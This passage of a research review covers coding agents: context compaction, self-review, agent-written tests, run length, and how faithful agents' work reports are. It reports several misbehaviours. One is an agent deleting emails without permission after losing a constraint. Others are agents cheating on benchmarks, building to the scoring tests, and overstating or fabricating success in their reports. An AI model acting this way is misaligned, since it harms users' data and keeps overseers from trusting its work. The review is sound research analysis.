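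Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch. They forced compaction at thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have million-token windows, did about equally well at every threshold, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest one. The older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on the research papers at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward. The sample was small, with two runs per setting on three papers, but the difference between models fits the AutoCompact result. How well an agent handles compaction depends partly on whether its training prepared it to write a usable summary and work from one.

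### Choosing what to keep

A summary can also fail because it contains the wrong things. In *SWE Context Bench*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fix 99 bugs, each related to one that an agent had worked on before. They varied how much of the earlier work the model received.

| Earlier work available to the agent | Bugs fixed, of 99 |
|---|---|
| None | 26 |
| The summary of the related task (about 217 tokens) | 34 |
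| The full log of the related task (about 25,600 tokens) | 27 |
| All the summaries, with the agent choosing | 22 |
| All the full logs, with the agent choosing | 26 |

The right summary helped more than the full log it came from, even though the log contained everything in the summary. But when the agent had to choose among summaries, it picked the right one for only 36% of the bugs and fixed slightly fewer bugs than it did with no help.

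These differences amount to only a few bugs. On the benchmark's full set of 376, the right summary raised Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 19.7% to 23.4% and GPT-5.3 Codex's from 22.6% to 23.9%. In at least 113 of those cases, the project's developers had fixed both bugs with the same set of changes, so the summary may have described much of the answer.

The researchers also knew which earlier task was relevant, because they could follow the links between bug reports. A model that compacts a session must choose what to keep before it sees the next request, which is how the warning in bar.ts gets lost. This is probably the main reason why a good summary can work better than a full history in an experiment, while automatic compaction shows no such advantage.

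So far, agents make little use of a saved copy of their full history, even when they can look things up in it. An agent has little reason to search that history if its remaining context doesn't show what was removed. In the experiments by Fan and colleagues, agents with a 128,000-token window used the recall command about seven times per thousand tasks, and having the command didn't improve their success. Salle and colleagues saved each conversation to a file before compacting it and told the agent where to find the file. With this file available, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did no better on the research papers, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse.

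### Which instructions survive

Benchmarks can hide some of the loss, because the task stays the same and the agent can reread its progress in files. Users' instructions, however, often exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions with compaction and used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated and that still applied. The next summary kept 81% of them. It dropped 6% of the requirements about what to build, such as logging the user out on every device, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of limits on what the agent could touch, such as not editing the payment code.

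One of their benchmarks also had three rules against cheating, which forbade copying the original program, using the internet and submitting anything but original work. On average, summaries by Opus 4.6 left out 0.5 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 left out 1.8, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7, although the summariser had been explicitly told to include constraints. Across the models, the average rose from 0.9 missing rules in the first summary to 1.9 in the tenth. Some of that rise may be because the GPT models, which dropped more rules, also compacted more often and so wrote more of the later summaries. The lost rules didn't explain why agents cheated, since the cheating began before the first compaction.

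Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, report far worse retention. They inserted one constraint at the start of each history of about 100,000 tokens, and on average only 17% of these constraints survived summarisation. Many of the histories were stitched together from separate conversations. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that were already present in coding sessions. Most of the summarisers were small open-weight models, which may explain much of the difference from the 81% in real sessions. Retention was better with shorter histories.

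They also tested whether losing a constraint changes what an agent does, because an agent had reportedly deleted a user's emails. An agent running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to suggest emails for deletion but not delete any until told to. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the constraint and in 28 of the 75 where the constraint was missing.

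Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Wang and colleagues also had a small model read only the user's messages and keep a separate list of constraints, which the harness added to each summary. This preserved over 90% of the constraints in all three of their controlled settings. A Claude Code user can get some of the same protection by putting lasting rules in the project's main instruction file.

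### The agent reads its own notes

Compaction can also change what an agent believes it has decided. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied a session in which an agent had to find out why text copied from a terminal program came out with broken lines. The agent discovered that it could intercept the program's copy function and clean the text there. It settled on that plan in its reasoning, but the session compacted before it wrote the code. After compaction, the agent built a workaround and told the user that the plan it had chosen was impossible.

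The researchers restarted the session many times from the moment before compaction. With compaction switched off, the agent carried out its plan in all 15 runs. With the harness's default summary, it did so in 13 of 35. The agent had stated the decision only in its reasoning, which the summariser never received. With a method that kept the user's messages and all the agent's visible text word for word, and let the agent search the old session, it carried out the plan in 24 of 35 runs.

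A newer model, GPT-6.1 Terra, continued the same session and abandoned the plan in all 20 runs with the default summary. All its summaries described the session as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the copying. With the word-for-word method and no access to the earlier reasoning, Terra followed the plan in 14 of 20 runs. This single case shows that an agent can lose a plan while the code stays the same, but it can't show how often that happens. The researchers chose it because compaction had already gone wrong in it, and they designed the better method themselves.

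Compaction replaces the record of a session with a summary, and the agent can't compare the two unless it goes back to the original. Even an accurate summary can fail to guide the agent. In one AutoCompact run, the summary mentioned an unresolved syntax error but gave the next step as finishing the task, and the repair failed with a syntax error.

When a user asks in the afternoon why the agent rejected sixty seconds for retired login keys, the answer therefore depends on whether the summary kept the failed test. If it didn't, the agent may still offer a plausible reason worked out from the code, as a new agent could. A compacted session is in this respect much like a fresh session with a handoff note, except that the model wrote the note itself, usually without knowing what the user would ask next.

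## Experiments on agents checking their own work

If a long session gives an agent a better grasp of its feature, the agent should be better than an outsider at finding its own mistakes. It has a record of what the user asked for and which approaches failed. But it may also carry the misunderstanding that caused a mistake. In the login example, suppose the agent wrongly believes that the ten seconds start when the browser first receives its key, rather than when the server replaces it. The agent will write both the code and its test based on that belief, so the test will pass. A reviewer who has read only the requirements has no reason to start with the same belief.

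### Reviewing with and without the history

In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) compared the two kinds of reviewer directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 short pieces: ten Python functions, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each piece contained five planted errors, such as a date function that counted Saturday as a working day. The same model then reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. Precision, recall and F1 are calculated as they were for Sapunov's code maps, with planted errors in place of links.

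| Review | What the reviewer could see | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session | The work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | The full history | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session with the request | The work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | The full history and the first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

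A second review in the same session did clearly worse than a review in a fresh session. The fresh-session review scored only 1.5 points higher than a single same-session review, a difference that could easily be chance.

These results are revised. The first version of the paper reported that the fresh session beat all three alternatives and that the ranking held in every run. Song rechecked the records and found that the fresh session had come first in only one run, with an F1 of 37.2%. In the other two it scored 25.0% and 23.7%.

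Song couldn't confirm that the findings from one run of the single same-session review were unedited model output, because the script that wrote the result files already contained 92% of them word for word. Song therefore excluded the run, which was the weakest of the three same-session runs. Including it would have made the fresh session's lead statistically significant. The remaining records don't include raw model output either.

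Another problem with the comparison is that the same-session reviewers wrote in Korean and the fresh ones in English. Because the scoring relied partly on matching keywords with Korean descriptions of the errors, this difference could have favoured either side.

The work under review was also short, typically 5,000 tokens or less, while Song puts an ordinary working session at over 50,000. The experiment therefore can't show how 400,000 tokens of history would affect a review. It does offer modest evidence against the popular view, because the reviewer with the full history found about the same share of the errors as the reviewer with none.

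### Mistakes the model made itself

Planted errors are an easy test of self-review because the model's own reasoning did not produce them. Earlier evidence suggests that models treat an error differently depending on who appears to have made it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, July 2025) placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continued. The simplest errors were as basic as 1 + 1 = 3.

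Tsui called the difference the "self-correction blind spot" and measured it as the relative drop in a model's accuracy when an error appears to be its own rather than the user's. If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the user made the error, but only 28% of the time when the error is in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80 = 65%. The average was 64.5% across 14 open-source models, none of which reasoned before answering. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were often able to correct errors that they otherwise left uncorrected.

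Current coding agents mostly run on reasoning models, whose training data contains many examples of a model correcting itself, so their blind spot may well be much smaller. But reviewing work in a new conversation may help less than expected, because it can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. Tsui also found that models caught only 4.3–10.8% of the mistakes they had really made when these were presented as someone else's.

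Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on code in *Self-Attribution Bias*. Models wrote repairs for real bugs and rated how likely each repair was to be correct. The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated repairs that passed the tests from those that failed. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing repair gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half.

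The figure was 0.99 when the model rated its repair in a new conversation, 0.92 when it did so later in the same conversation, and 0.89 when it wrote and rated the repair in a single reply. So in a new conversation the model put about one pair in a hundred in the wrong order, compared with about one in ten otherwise. Ratings rose most for incorrect repairs, which a reviewer most needs to catch.

When a different model had written the repairs, the figure stayed at 0.99 even in the same-conversation format. This may be why Song found so little difference with planted errors. Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the code didn't cause the bias either. Having just produced the code seems to matter, but Khullar and colleagues tested only short exchanges with models from 2025 and earlier.

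### Stopping when a check passes

Unlike these reviewers, a coding agent usually has tests to run. The question is whether it writes tests that could prove it wrong.

Lyu and colleagues, who had agents rebuild existing programs, also read through 17 ordinary single-agent runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on seven hard programs. Each run ended when the agent judged its work complete. In all 17, the agent stopped right after a check passed, while many hidden tests still failed. The agent's own tests for skeema, a database tool, never connected to a database. On atlas, another database tool, the agent stopped with 47% of the hidden tests passing.

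The researchers then also asked the model to try every part of the original program before writing any code, and to check each recorded behaviour before finishing. The score on atlas rose to 75%. They repeated the comparison on sixteen hard programs with three generations of the model.

| Model | Hidden tests passed | Minutes before stopping | Comparisons with the original program | Average gain from the added request |
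|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 32 | 15.3 | +6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 19 | 7 | +0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 67 | 19 | −1.5 points |

GPT-6.1 Sol worked more than twice as long as GPT-5.6 Sol before stopping, passed far more hidden tests and gained nothing from the reminder. Stopping early therefore seems to be partly a habit that newer models are losing, though Claude Opus 5.5 still stopped on atlas after an hour with 81.7% of the tests passing. It reached 91.1% when the researchers kept it working for four hours, but each result comes from a single run.

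The table gives some support to the idea that more work produces a better result, but GPT-6.1 Sol may also be a better programmer. The added request is a cleaner test because the model stays the same, but its results are less impressive. GPT-5.6 Sol's median gain was only 1.3 points, so a few programs such as atlas account for most of the average gain. The extra checking also required the original program for comparison.

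### Tests that share the author's assumptions

An agent can check its work repeatedly and still miss a mistake if all its checks are similar. Lyu and colleagues examined 15 cases in multi-agent runs where an edit broke coupled code, meaning code that many features pass through. In 14 of them, the agent ran its own tests after the edit, but none of the tests used an input that the edited code now rejected.

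An agent rebuilding the solar compiler added an error check that rejected any string followed by a line break, a pattern that appears in every import line. The agent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs. It was testing the situation it had in mind when it wrote the check, and a person who had just made that edit could easily do the same.

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) classifies 249 runs in which agents submitted incorrect engineering-simulation code. In 71 runs (28.5%), the agent's test contained the same unchecked assumption or error as the code. Another category covers 30 runs in which the agent adjusted the test to fit the code. Language models classified the runs, so the exact shares are uncertain.

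A passing test is much less informative when the test can contain the same mistake as the program. Suppose 25 of 100 programs are wrong, and the tests catch 80% of the wrong ones and pass every correct one. Then 80 programs pass, and 5 of them are wrong. Now suppose that for 10 of the 25 wrong programs, the test contains the same mistake and can't catch it. The tests still catch 80% of the other 15, or 12, so 88 programs pass and 13 of them are wrong. The share of faulty programs among those that pass rises from 6% to 15%.

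Being good at writing code doesn't guarantee being good at writing tests. In the same simulation study, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote correct code in 87.1% of single attempts, the best result of 15 models, but only 49.9% of its tests accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.4% on code and 82.6% on tests. Among the five senses of understanding, changing code successfully and predicting how it might fail appear to be partly separate skills.

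For ordinary bug fixes, an agent's new tests may make little difference. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, asked four models to write more or fewer test files than usual while repairing 500 bugs. The number of bugs each model fixed changed by 0 to 13, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The models, from late 2025, didn't always follow the request, and they could still run the projects' existing tests.

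### A fresh reviewer without outside evidence

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested newer agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, on chains of 20 requests. Every request started with an empty conversation, so a cluttered history couldn't have caused their mistakes. The agents still submitted work once their own tests passed, but those tests barely lowered the chance of a mistake.

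The researchers also had models judge finished implementations without knowing who had written them. The verdicts were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the near-perfect separation that Khullar and colleagues found in new conversations. A likely explanation is that the models in Khullar's study wrote each repair in one attempt, without running it, so many of the failures were probably crude. Agents that test their work have already removed the crude failures, leaving the mistakes their tests missed.

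Information from outside the agent helped more. When agents received a message that verification had failed and had one chance to make a repair, the share of chains completed rose from 51% to 59%. Agents fixed between a tenth and a third of their mistakes with this message alone, and between a quarter and a half when it also named the failing test. However, the repairs also raised the share of chains in which a working feature broke along the way by 3 to 9 points.

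An outside check also catches only the problems it tests for. *Building to the Test* (2026), a study of agents asked to build software libraries, reports that agents with access to the scoring tests passed them with a throwaway demonstration program and left the requested library unused or missing.

### Reviewers that trust the comments

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a benchmark that shows where reviews by a separate agent go wrong. Its 1,000 review tasks come from bugs that people had confirmed and fixed in 98 open-source projects, each traced back to the change that introduced it. The reviewing agent received the change, its title and description, and the whole repository, but no hint that there was a bug.

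Across six leading models, agents opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs, commented on it in 80.2% and found the bug in 56.2%. Most failures therefore happened after the agent had opened the faulty file. Claude Opus 5, the best model tested, found the bug in 75% of runs. The agents mostly read and searched, and only 8% of their steps ran code.

Some agents believed the author's description of what the code did. In one task from Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a comment and the description of the change both stated the intended behaviour, but the code did not implement it. Every model approved the faulty condition. In a task from the search engine Elasticsearch, Opus 5 assumed the faulty line was correct and judged other parts of the file against it. Yang and colleagues found these cases by reading a sample of 20 tasks, so the cases don't show how common the problem is.

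A comment and a short description were enough to mislead these reviewers, who had not seen the author's conversation. An agent reviewing its own long session has far more of the same material. If the login code measures the ten seconds from the wrong moment, the session may contain a plan, a comment, a test and a summary that all describe the timing as correct. A reviewer could mistake these for four independent pieces of evidence, when they all repeat the same mistaken belief.

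Experiments on security reviews support the concern, though they used short prompts. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) reports that every model tested detected fewer vulnerabilities when the code was framed positively and more when it was framed as a possible violation. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites work by Shahriar and colleagues in which labels such as "marked SAFE" mainly changed how willing models were to flag code rather than how well they told good code from bad. An author's confident reasoning could likewise make a reviewer more lenient about everything, while an anxiously worded log full of failures might make it too strict.

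### What an outsider doesn't know

The argument for keeping the history is that a reviewer has to know what the code is for. In the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, the odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when the bug was visible in the change itself as when finding it required wider knowledge of the project or running the code. Performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large company repositories, where more of the bugs depended on such knowledge. The user's explanation of why the server accepts a retired key may exist only in the session.

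Without that explanation, a careful outsider could report the ten seconds as a security hole. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) traces similar false alarms to agents' checks that required more than the written specification did. Even though they were given the specification, none of the four agents tested produced faithful checks for more than 63% of the tasks.

An outsider may also find real problems that nobody wants fixed. In *PROBE* (2026), agents searched whole repositories for bugs. The best configuration found 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers had fixed, and at most 8.1% of any configuration's findings matched one of those bugs. Most of the other findings were real bugs, but the agents had different priorities from the maintainers.

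The harm from false alarms depends on how often the code is wrong. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) gave six models short programs with their written requirements. After corrections for mislabelled programs, the models rejected 3.7% of correct programs when they gave only a verdict, and 5.9% when they also had to explain the problem and propose a fix. A coding agent in the same role accepted no faulty programs but rejected 18.2% of the correct ones.

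If 10 of 100 submissions are faulty, a reviewer that catches nearly all of them also rejects about 5 good ones at a 5.9% false-alarm rate. At 18.2%, it rejects about 16 good ones, so most of its rejections are wrong. Farrag's reviewers knew the requirements, so a reviewer that has to guess them would probably do worse.

One compromise is to give a fresh reviewer the requirements but not the author's reasoning. This didn't help in Song's experiment, where fresh reviewers who saw the original request scored 4.8 points lower than those who didn't, though the difference narrowly missed significance. But the tasks were short, and the planted errors mostly didn't depend on the request.

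GPT-5.6 Sol did better in a small study with precisely stated tasks. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had it audit 24 programs, each with a formal proof that a computer had accepted. In half of them, the proof hid a defect. One proof used a rule that skipped the faulty code and asserted the desired result. The audits caught all 12 defects and accepted all 12 sound programs. With so few cases, the true rate for either result could be as low as 76%, and the researchers had built the defects themselves.

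In *Independent Patch Verification for Coding Agents with a Bidirectional Reconstruct-and-Verify Framework* (2026), a separate verifier reads the coding agent's log without seeing the finished repair. It works out which repair the evidence in the log supports, then compares that with the agent's repair. This could expose a repair that doesn't follow from the agent's own findings. It is less likely to help if the agent misread the requirement at the start, because the log will then support the wrong repair too.

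## Logs of sessions: what length predicts and what agents report

Researchers now have the trajectories and work reports of thousands of runs, many of them from ordinary work rather than experiments. The drawback is that nobody chose how long each run would be. An agent may run long because it is thorough, because it is stuck or because its task is hard, and each of these would link length to success differently.

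### Failed runs are usually longer

*Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) examined 120 runs, 40 from each of three early agents. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps and its successful ones 22. But RepairAgent ran until it found a fix or reached its 40-step limit, so its failed runs were bound to be long. AutoCodeRover, which stopped once it applied a repair, took about as many steps whether it succeeded or failed. OpenHands took more steps when it failed but read more tokens when it succeeded.

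*Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) found a more regular pattern in three agents' attempts to fix real bugs from SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. Failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones. Step counts are hard to compare between agents, though. On Verified, SWE-agent averaged 152 steps when it succeeded, while OpenHands averaged 99 when it failed. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) adds that studies like these mix different models and harnesses, and that shorter runs may look more successful only because of a harness's stopping rule or step limit.

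The agent had changed the right file in 72% to 81% of the failed runs on Lite and 59% to 67% of those on Verified. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite the Lite figures in *Turning Interaction History into Execution State* and infer that the extra steps in failed runs did not go into locating the bug. The figures don't support that inference, because Majgaonkar and colleagues compared the agent's finished repair with the developers' own, which doesn't show when the agent found the file. An agent that searched for 90 steps and edited the right file in the last ten would also count as having changed the right file.

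Agents can also find the right file and still fail to fix the bug. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examines twelve bugs that none of 19 agents had fixed, though each needed at most ten changed lines in one file. The best agent found the right file all twelve times and edited it ten times. One of the bugs was in matplotlib, a charting library, which doubles a figure's resolution on high-density screens. It was saving the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again every time a user saved and reopened a figure. The agent worked this out but misjudged where in the program to fix it. Over 61 steps, it edited four files to stop the doubling, while the developers' three-line fix restores the original value before saving.

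Recent work that counts tokens instead of steps finds the same pattern. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) compares 35 successive releases of an agent's harness. Solved tasks took an average of 7.2 tool calls and 258,700 tokens, while unsolved tasks took 12.95 calls and 697,700 tokens. But a release's overall token use had almost no correlation with its success (−0.02).

### Hard tasks make for long runs

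Long runs may fail more often because their tasks are harder, so the figures don't establish that length itself causes failure. Suppose an agent attempts 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and the hard ones take more steps and fail more often. Its long runs would then fail more often than its short ones even if length had no effect.

| | Successful runs | Their average steps | Failed runs | Their average steps |
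|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 90 | 22 | 10 | 18 |
| Hard tasks | 30 | 62 | 70 | 58 |
| All tasks | 120 | 32 | 80 | 53 |

Failed runs were 66% longer than successful ones across all tasks. But successful runs took four more steps than failed ones among both the easy tasks and the hard tasks. The overall gap exists only because most failures were on hard tasks, where runs were longer.

Sorting real tasks by how hard they look to people wouldn't solve this. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared experts' time estimates for 500 bugs with the tokens agents used on them and found a weak match. Of the bugs experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average bug rated at over an hour. Comparing different runs on the same task is safer.

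Mehtiyev and Assunção analyzed 9,374 runs in which 19 agents each attempted the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Every agent's failed runs were longer on average than its successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when the researchers compared different agents on the same bug, using the 416 bugs that some agents fixed and others didn't, the successful runs tended to be longer. They averaged 44.0 steps, compared with 39.6 for failed runs, and were longer on 263 of the 416 bugs.

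So difficulty explains a good deal of the older finding. The reversal doesn't prove that longer runs help, because each agent tried each bug only once. Every comparison on a bug is therefore between different agents, and the better agents may simply tend to take more steps. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) gives figures for several models in one harness. Claude 3 Opus averaged 17 steps and solved 11.7% of its tasks, while Claude 4 averaged 65 steps and solved 59.0%. When Claude 4 fixes a bug that Claude 3 Opus doesn't, the successful run will usually be the longer one, whether or not the extra steps helped.

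Better models do not always take more steps, either. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) found that GPT-5.4 averaged 24.4 actions per task, while the later GPT-5.6 Sol averaged only 12.8. A comparison between agents could therefore link more steps to either better or worse models, depending on which models it includes.

### The same agent on the same task

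Bai and colleagues come closest to removing both problems. They had eight models, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5.2, attempt each of the 500 bugs four times in the same harness, then ranked each model's four attempts at a bug from cheapest to most expensive. The second-cheapest attempts succeeded slightly more often than the cheapest, but the two more expensive attempts did no better than the second-cheapest.

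The most expensive attempt typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many tokens. Tokens processed grow roughly with the square of the number of calls, so an attempt could use 30 times as many tokens with only five or six times as many calls.

This is some evidence against the claim that understanding grows with the number of tokens used. If the claim were true, the attempt that used the most tokens out of four should have been the most successful. But the result doesn't show that extra length does harm, because length depends partly on how the attempt is going, even when the agent and the task are held fixed. An attempt that begins with a wrong guess will tend to get longer as a result, and such attempts could hide a real benefit of being thorough.

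In the expensive attempts, the agent did often view and edit the same files repeatedly. Some agents also kept working after they had finished. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) reports tests of every intermediate solution an agent produced. Smaller models continued for hundreds or thousands of tokens after their first fully working solution. Those extra tokens couldn't raise the success rate, though they may have changed the code in other ways.

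Wang and colleagues tested whether repetition harms agents' work in addition to costing money. They built a layer called Ledger that tracks what an agent has read and what has changed since. If the agent tries to re-read a file that hasn't changed, Ledger refers it to the earlier result. If the agent repeats a test without having edited anything, Ledger lets the test run but adds a warning. It also shows the agent a short list of the files it has read and edited, and marks which reads may be out of date.

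On the 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified, Ledger raised GPT-5 mini's success rate from 56.2% to 64.2% and MiniMax M2.5's from 75.8% to 81.0%, while cutting costs by about 30%. Task difficulty can't explain these gains, because the bugs were the same with and without Ledger. The harness from Zheng and colleagues, which kept one current copy of each file, saved work without changing success much. Ledger's higher success rate probably comes from acting on repeated commands, since Wang and colleagues credit that part with most of the improvement and the list with most of the savings. So at least some of the tokens in a normal run don't help the agent.

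Cutting text indiscriminately can raise costs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) mentions a case from earlier work where removing 38.4% of the tool output raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns looking for the missing text.

Other long runs are long because the agent is careful. Badertdinov and Golubev compared runs of Claude Opus 4.8 at different effort settings, which users can choose. The average run took 31.3 actions at the lowest setting and 54.4 at the highest. More than half of the additional actions went into exploring and reading. The agent inspected the state of its work after its last edit in 12.7% of runs at the lowest setting and 66.8% at the highest.

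How an agent uses its steps seems to matter more than how many it takes. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two agents that used the same harness and took 37 and 36 actions on the same one-line bug. Claude 4 Sonnet explored the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and checked it several times. GPT-4 found the right file but produced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. Across all 19 agents, those that waited longer before their first edit solved more bugs (a correlation of 0.68). Stronger models tend to wait longer, so it isn't clear that waiting would help a weaker one.

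All of these runs are shorter than the sessions that the argument about understanding concerns. They involve dozens of steps on a single bug, while an agent that has worked on a feature all day may have made hundreds of calls across many requests.

### What a report leaves out

An agent might make 59 tool calls on the login feature and then report, "The server now accepts a retired key for ten seconds, and all twelve login tests pass." This report may be entirely true even though it leaves out nearly everything the agent did, so studies of work reports have to distinguish accuracy from completeness.

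*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares agents' final reports with logs of their actions. The data came from SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls from developers who agreed to have their work recorded. About 83% of the sessions came from Claude Code. The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its report, used a language model to split it into separate claims, and matched each claim to an action in the log. On average, the claims accounted for 9.4% of the actions.

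That figure is low largely because of how it was measured. Each claim could match only one action, so "I updated all twelve places that call this function" would count as one action, not twelve. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, which could cover at most 7% of those actions. Also, only the last message of each session was counted, though in a session with ten requests, the agent may already have reported on the first nine in earlier messages.

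A second measure has a similar limit, because a short report scores low even if it is completely accurate. The researchers gave a language model only the report and had it list the actions that the report implied, sorted into six types such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list against the log with F1, as Sapunov did with code maps, and the average was 0.20. The claim that a reader could recover about a fifth of the log is based on this average, but F1 combines precision and recall, so it isn't the share of actions recovered. If the log has 59 actions and the reader correctly infers four, with no wrong guesses, precision is 1, recall is 4/59 = 0.07 and F1 is 0.13. The median score in the study was 0.14, about the same as in this example.

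Both results are a useful warning that a report is a poor substitute for the log, but they are weak evidence about the agent's honesty or the quality of its work. Reports left out only 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code than in other sessions.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure whether the claims were true, but this measure failed. When simple rules couldn't match a claim to the log, a language model judged whether the log supported it. The researchers checked 99 of these judgements by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, while the human checker accepted only 36.

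The two raters agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 55.6%. Given how often each answered "supported", they would have agreed on 45.5% by chance. Cohen's kappa, the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved, was (55.6 − 45.5)/(100 − 45.5) = 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers therefore drew no conclusions from the model's finding that 35.3% of claims were unsupported. Because the model marked too many claims as supported, they expect the true share to be higher.

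Some of the claims that failed the hand check were plainly wrong. One agent reported that all tests passed, but its log contained only searches through the test files. Another reported creating a pull request (a proposal to merge its changes), but its log contained no command to create one.

The researchers also compared the order of work implied by each report with the log and the agent's earlier plan. When the agent had kept to its plan, the report tended to follow the log. The further the agent had strayed, the more its report resembled the abandoned plan (a correlation of 0.55). The comparison is coarse, because each report contained only about four claims and there were only six types of action. It still suggests that users should be careful with an agent's explanation of how it reached its solution when the session changed direction halfway.

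### Claims that agents took back

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) looked directly for false and unsupported claims. Like Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, they used SWE-chat, so both sets of results describe much the same developers.

The researchers started with 1,221 passages that an earlier study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting. They kept a case only if a user had challenged a claim about the work and the agent had then admitted or corrected the mistake. This left 395 claims from 297 cases. Two of the researchers compared the claims with the logs and could classify 339 of them.

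| Type of problem | Share of the 339 claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after pushing its changes to the wrong repository. |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when its own file listing showed ten. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without having isolated it. |
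| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent said its fix was in a pull request that had merged an hour before it wrote the fix. |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims had more than one problem. In nearly half of the overstated successes, the agent said something was complete when a required part was missing. In others, the code failed under a condition the agent had said it would handle, or the agent treated a limited check as proof that the whole feature worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the real program, saw it start in 19 milliseconds, and told the user it should start normally, but it hung when the user tried it.

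Most of these agents had done real work and run real tests. Only 13 of the 339 claims (3.8%) misstated whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. The usual mistake was about what the work had achieved. Many of these bad reports seem to repeat an agent's wrong prediction of how the code would behave, which is a failure in one of the five senses of understanding.

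But those shares depend heavily on what users notice. Someone who tries a feature and sees it hang will complain. Few people check whether an agent has correctly explained why a bug occurred, especially if the bug is gone. The true share of faulty explanations could therefore be much higher than 12.4%.

For the same reason, the cases can't give an overall rate of false reporting, since they leave out the reports that nobody challenged. Suppose 100 reports contain a false claim, users notice 30 of them and the agent admits 20. The collection will have 20 cases, but it could also have 20 if there had been 400 false reports and users had noticed a smaller share of them.

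An admission is weak evidence on its own because it is another message from the same agent, written just after a user has objected, and the agent may retract a true claim. The agent may also defend a false claim, which then never enters the collection. If the agent adds that it "assumed the tests had passed", this explanation needs checking as much as the original report did. Yang and colleagues reduced the first problem by checking the logs, which is why they left 56 of the 395 claims unclassified. They could not recover the false claims that agents had defended.

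### A random sample, and a detector

To gauge how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues also drew 500 sessions at random and took one report from each where they could. Of the 435 usable reports, 162 (37%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. They count a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the log establishes, so some of these claims may have been true. They don't present 37% as the rate for all of SWE-chat, partly because each report from a session with many reports was less likely to be sampled.

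They used these reports to test FaithDetector, a checker built on GPT-6 Astra. It reads each report with the log up to that point and looks for the types of problem found in the earlier cases. For comparison, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| | Unfaithful claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |
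| Same model, simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |

This is a good result for a separate reviewer with access to the log. The detector's true performance may be somewhat lower, because the researchers who built it also labelled the reports, so the detector and the labels could share mistakes.

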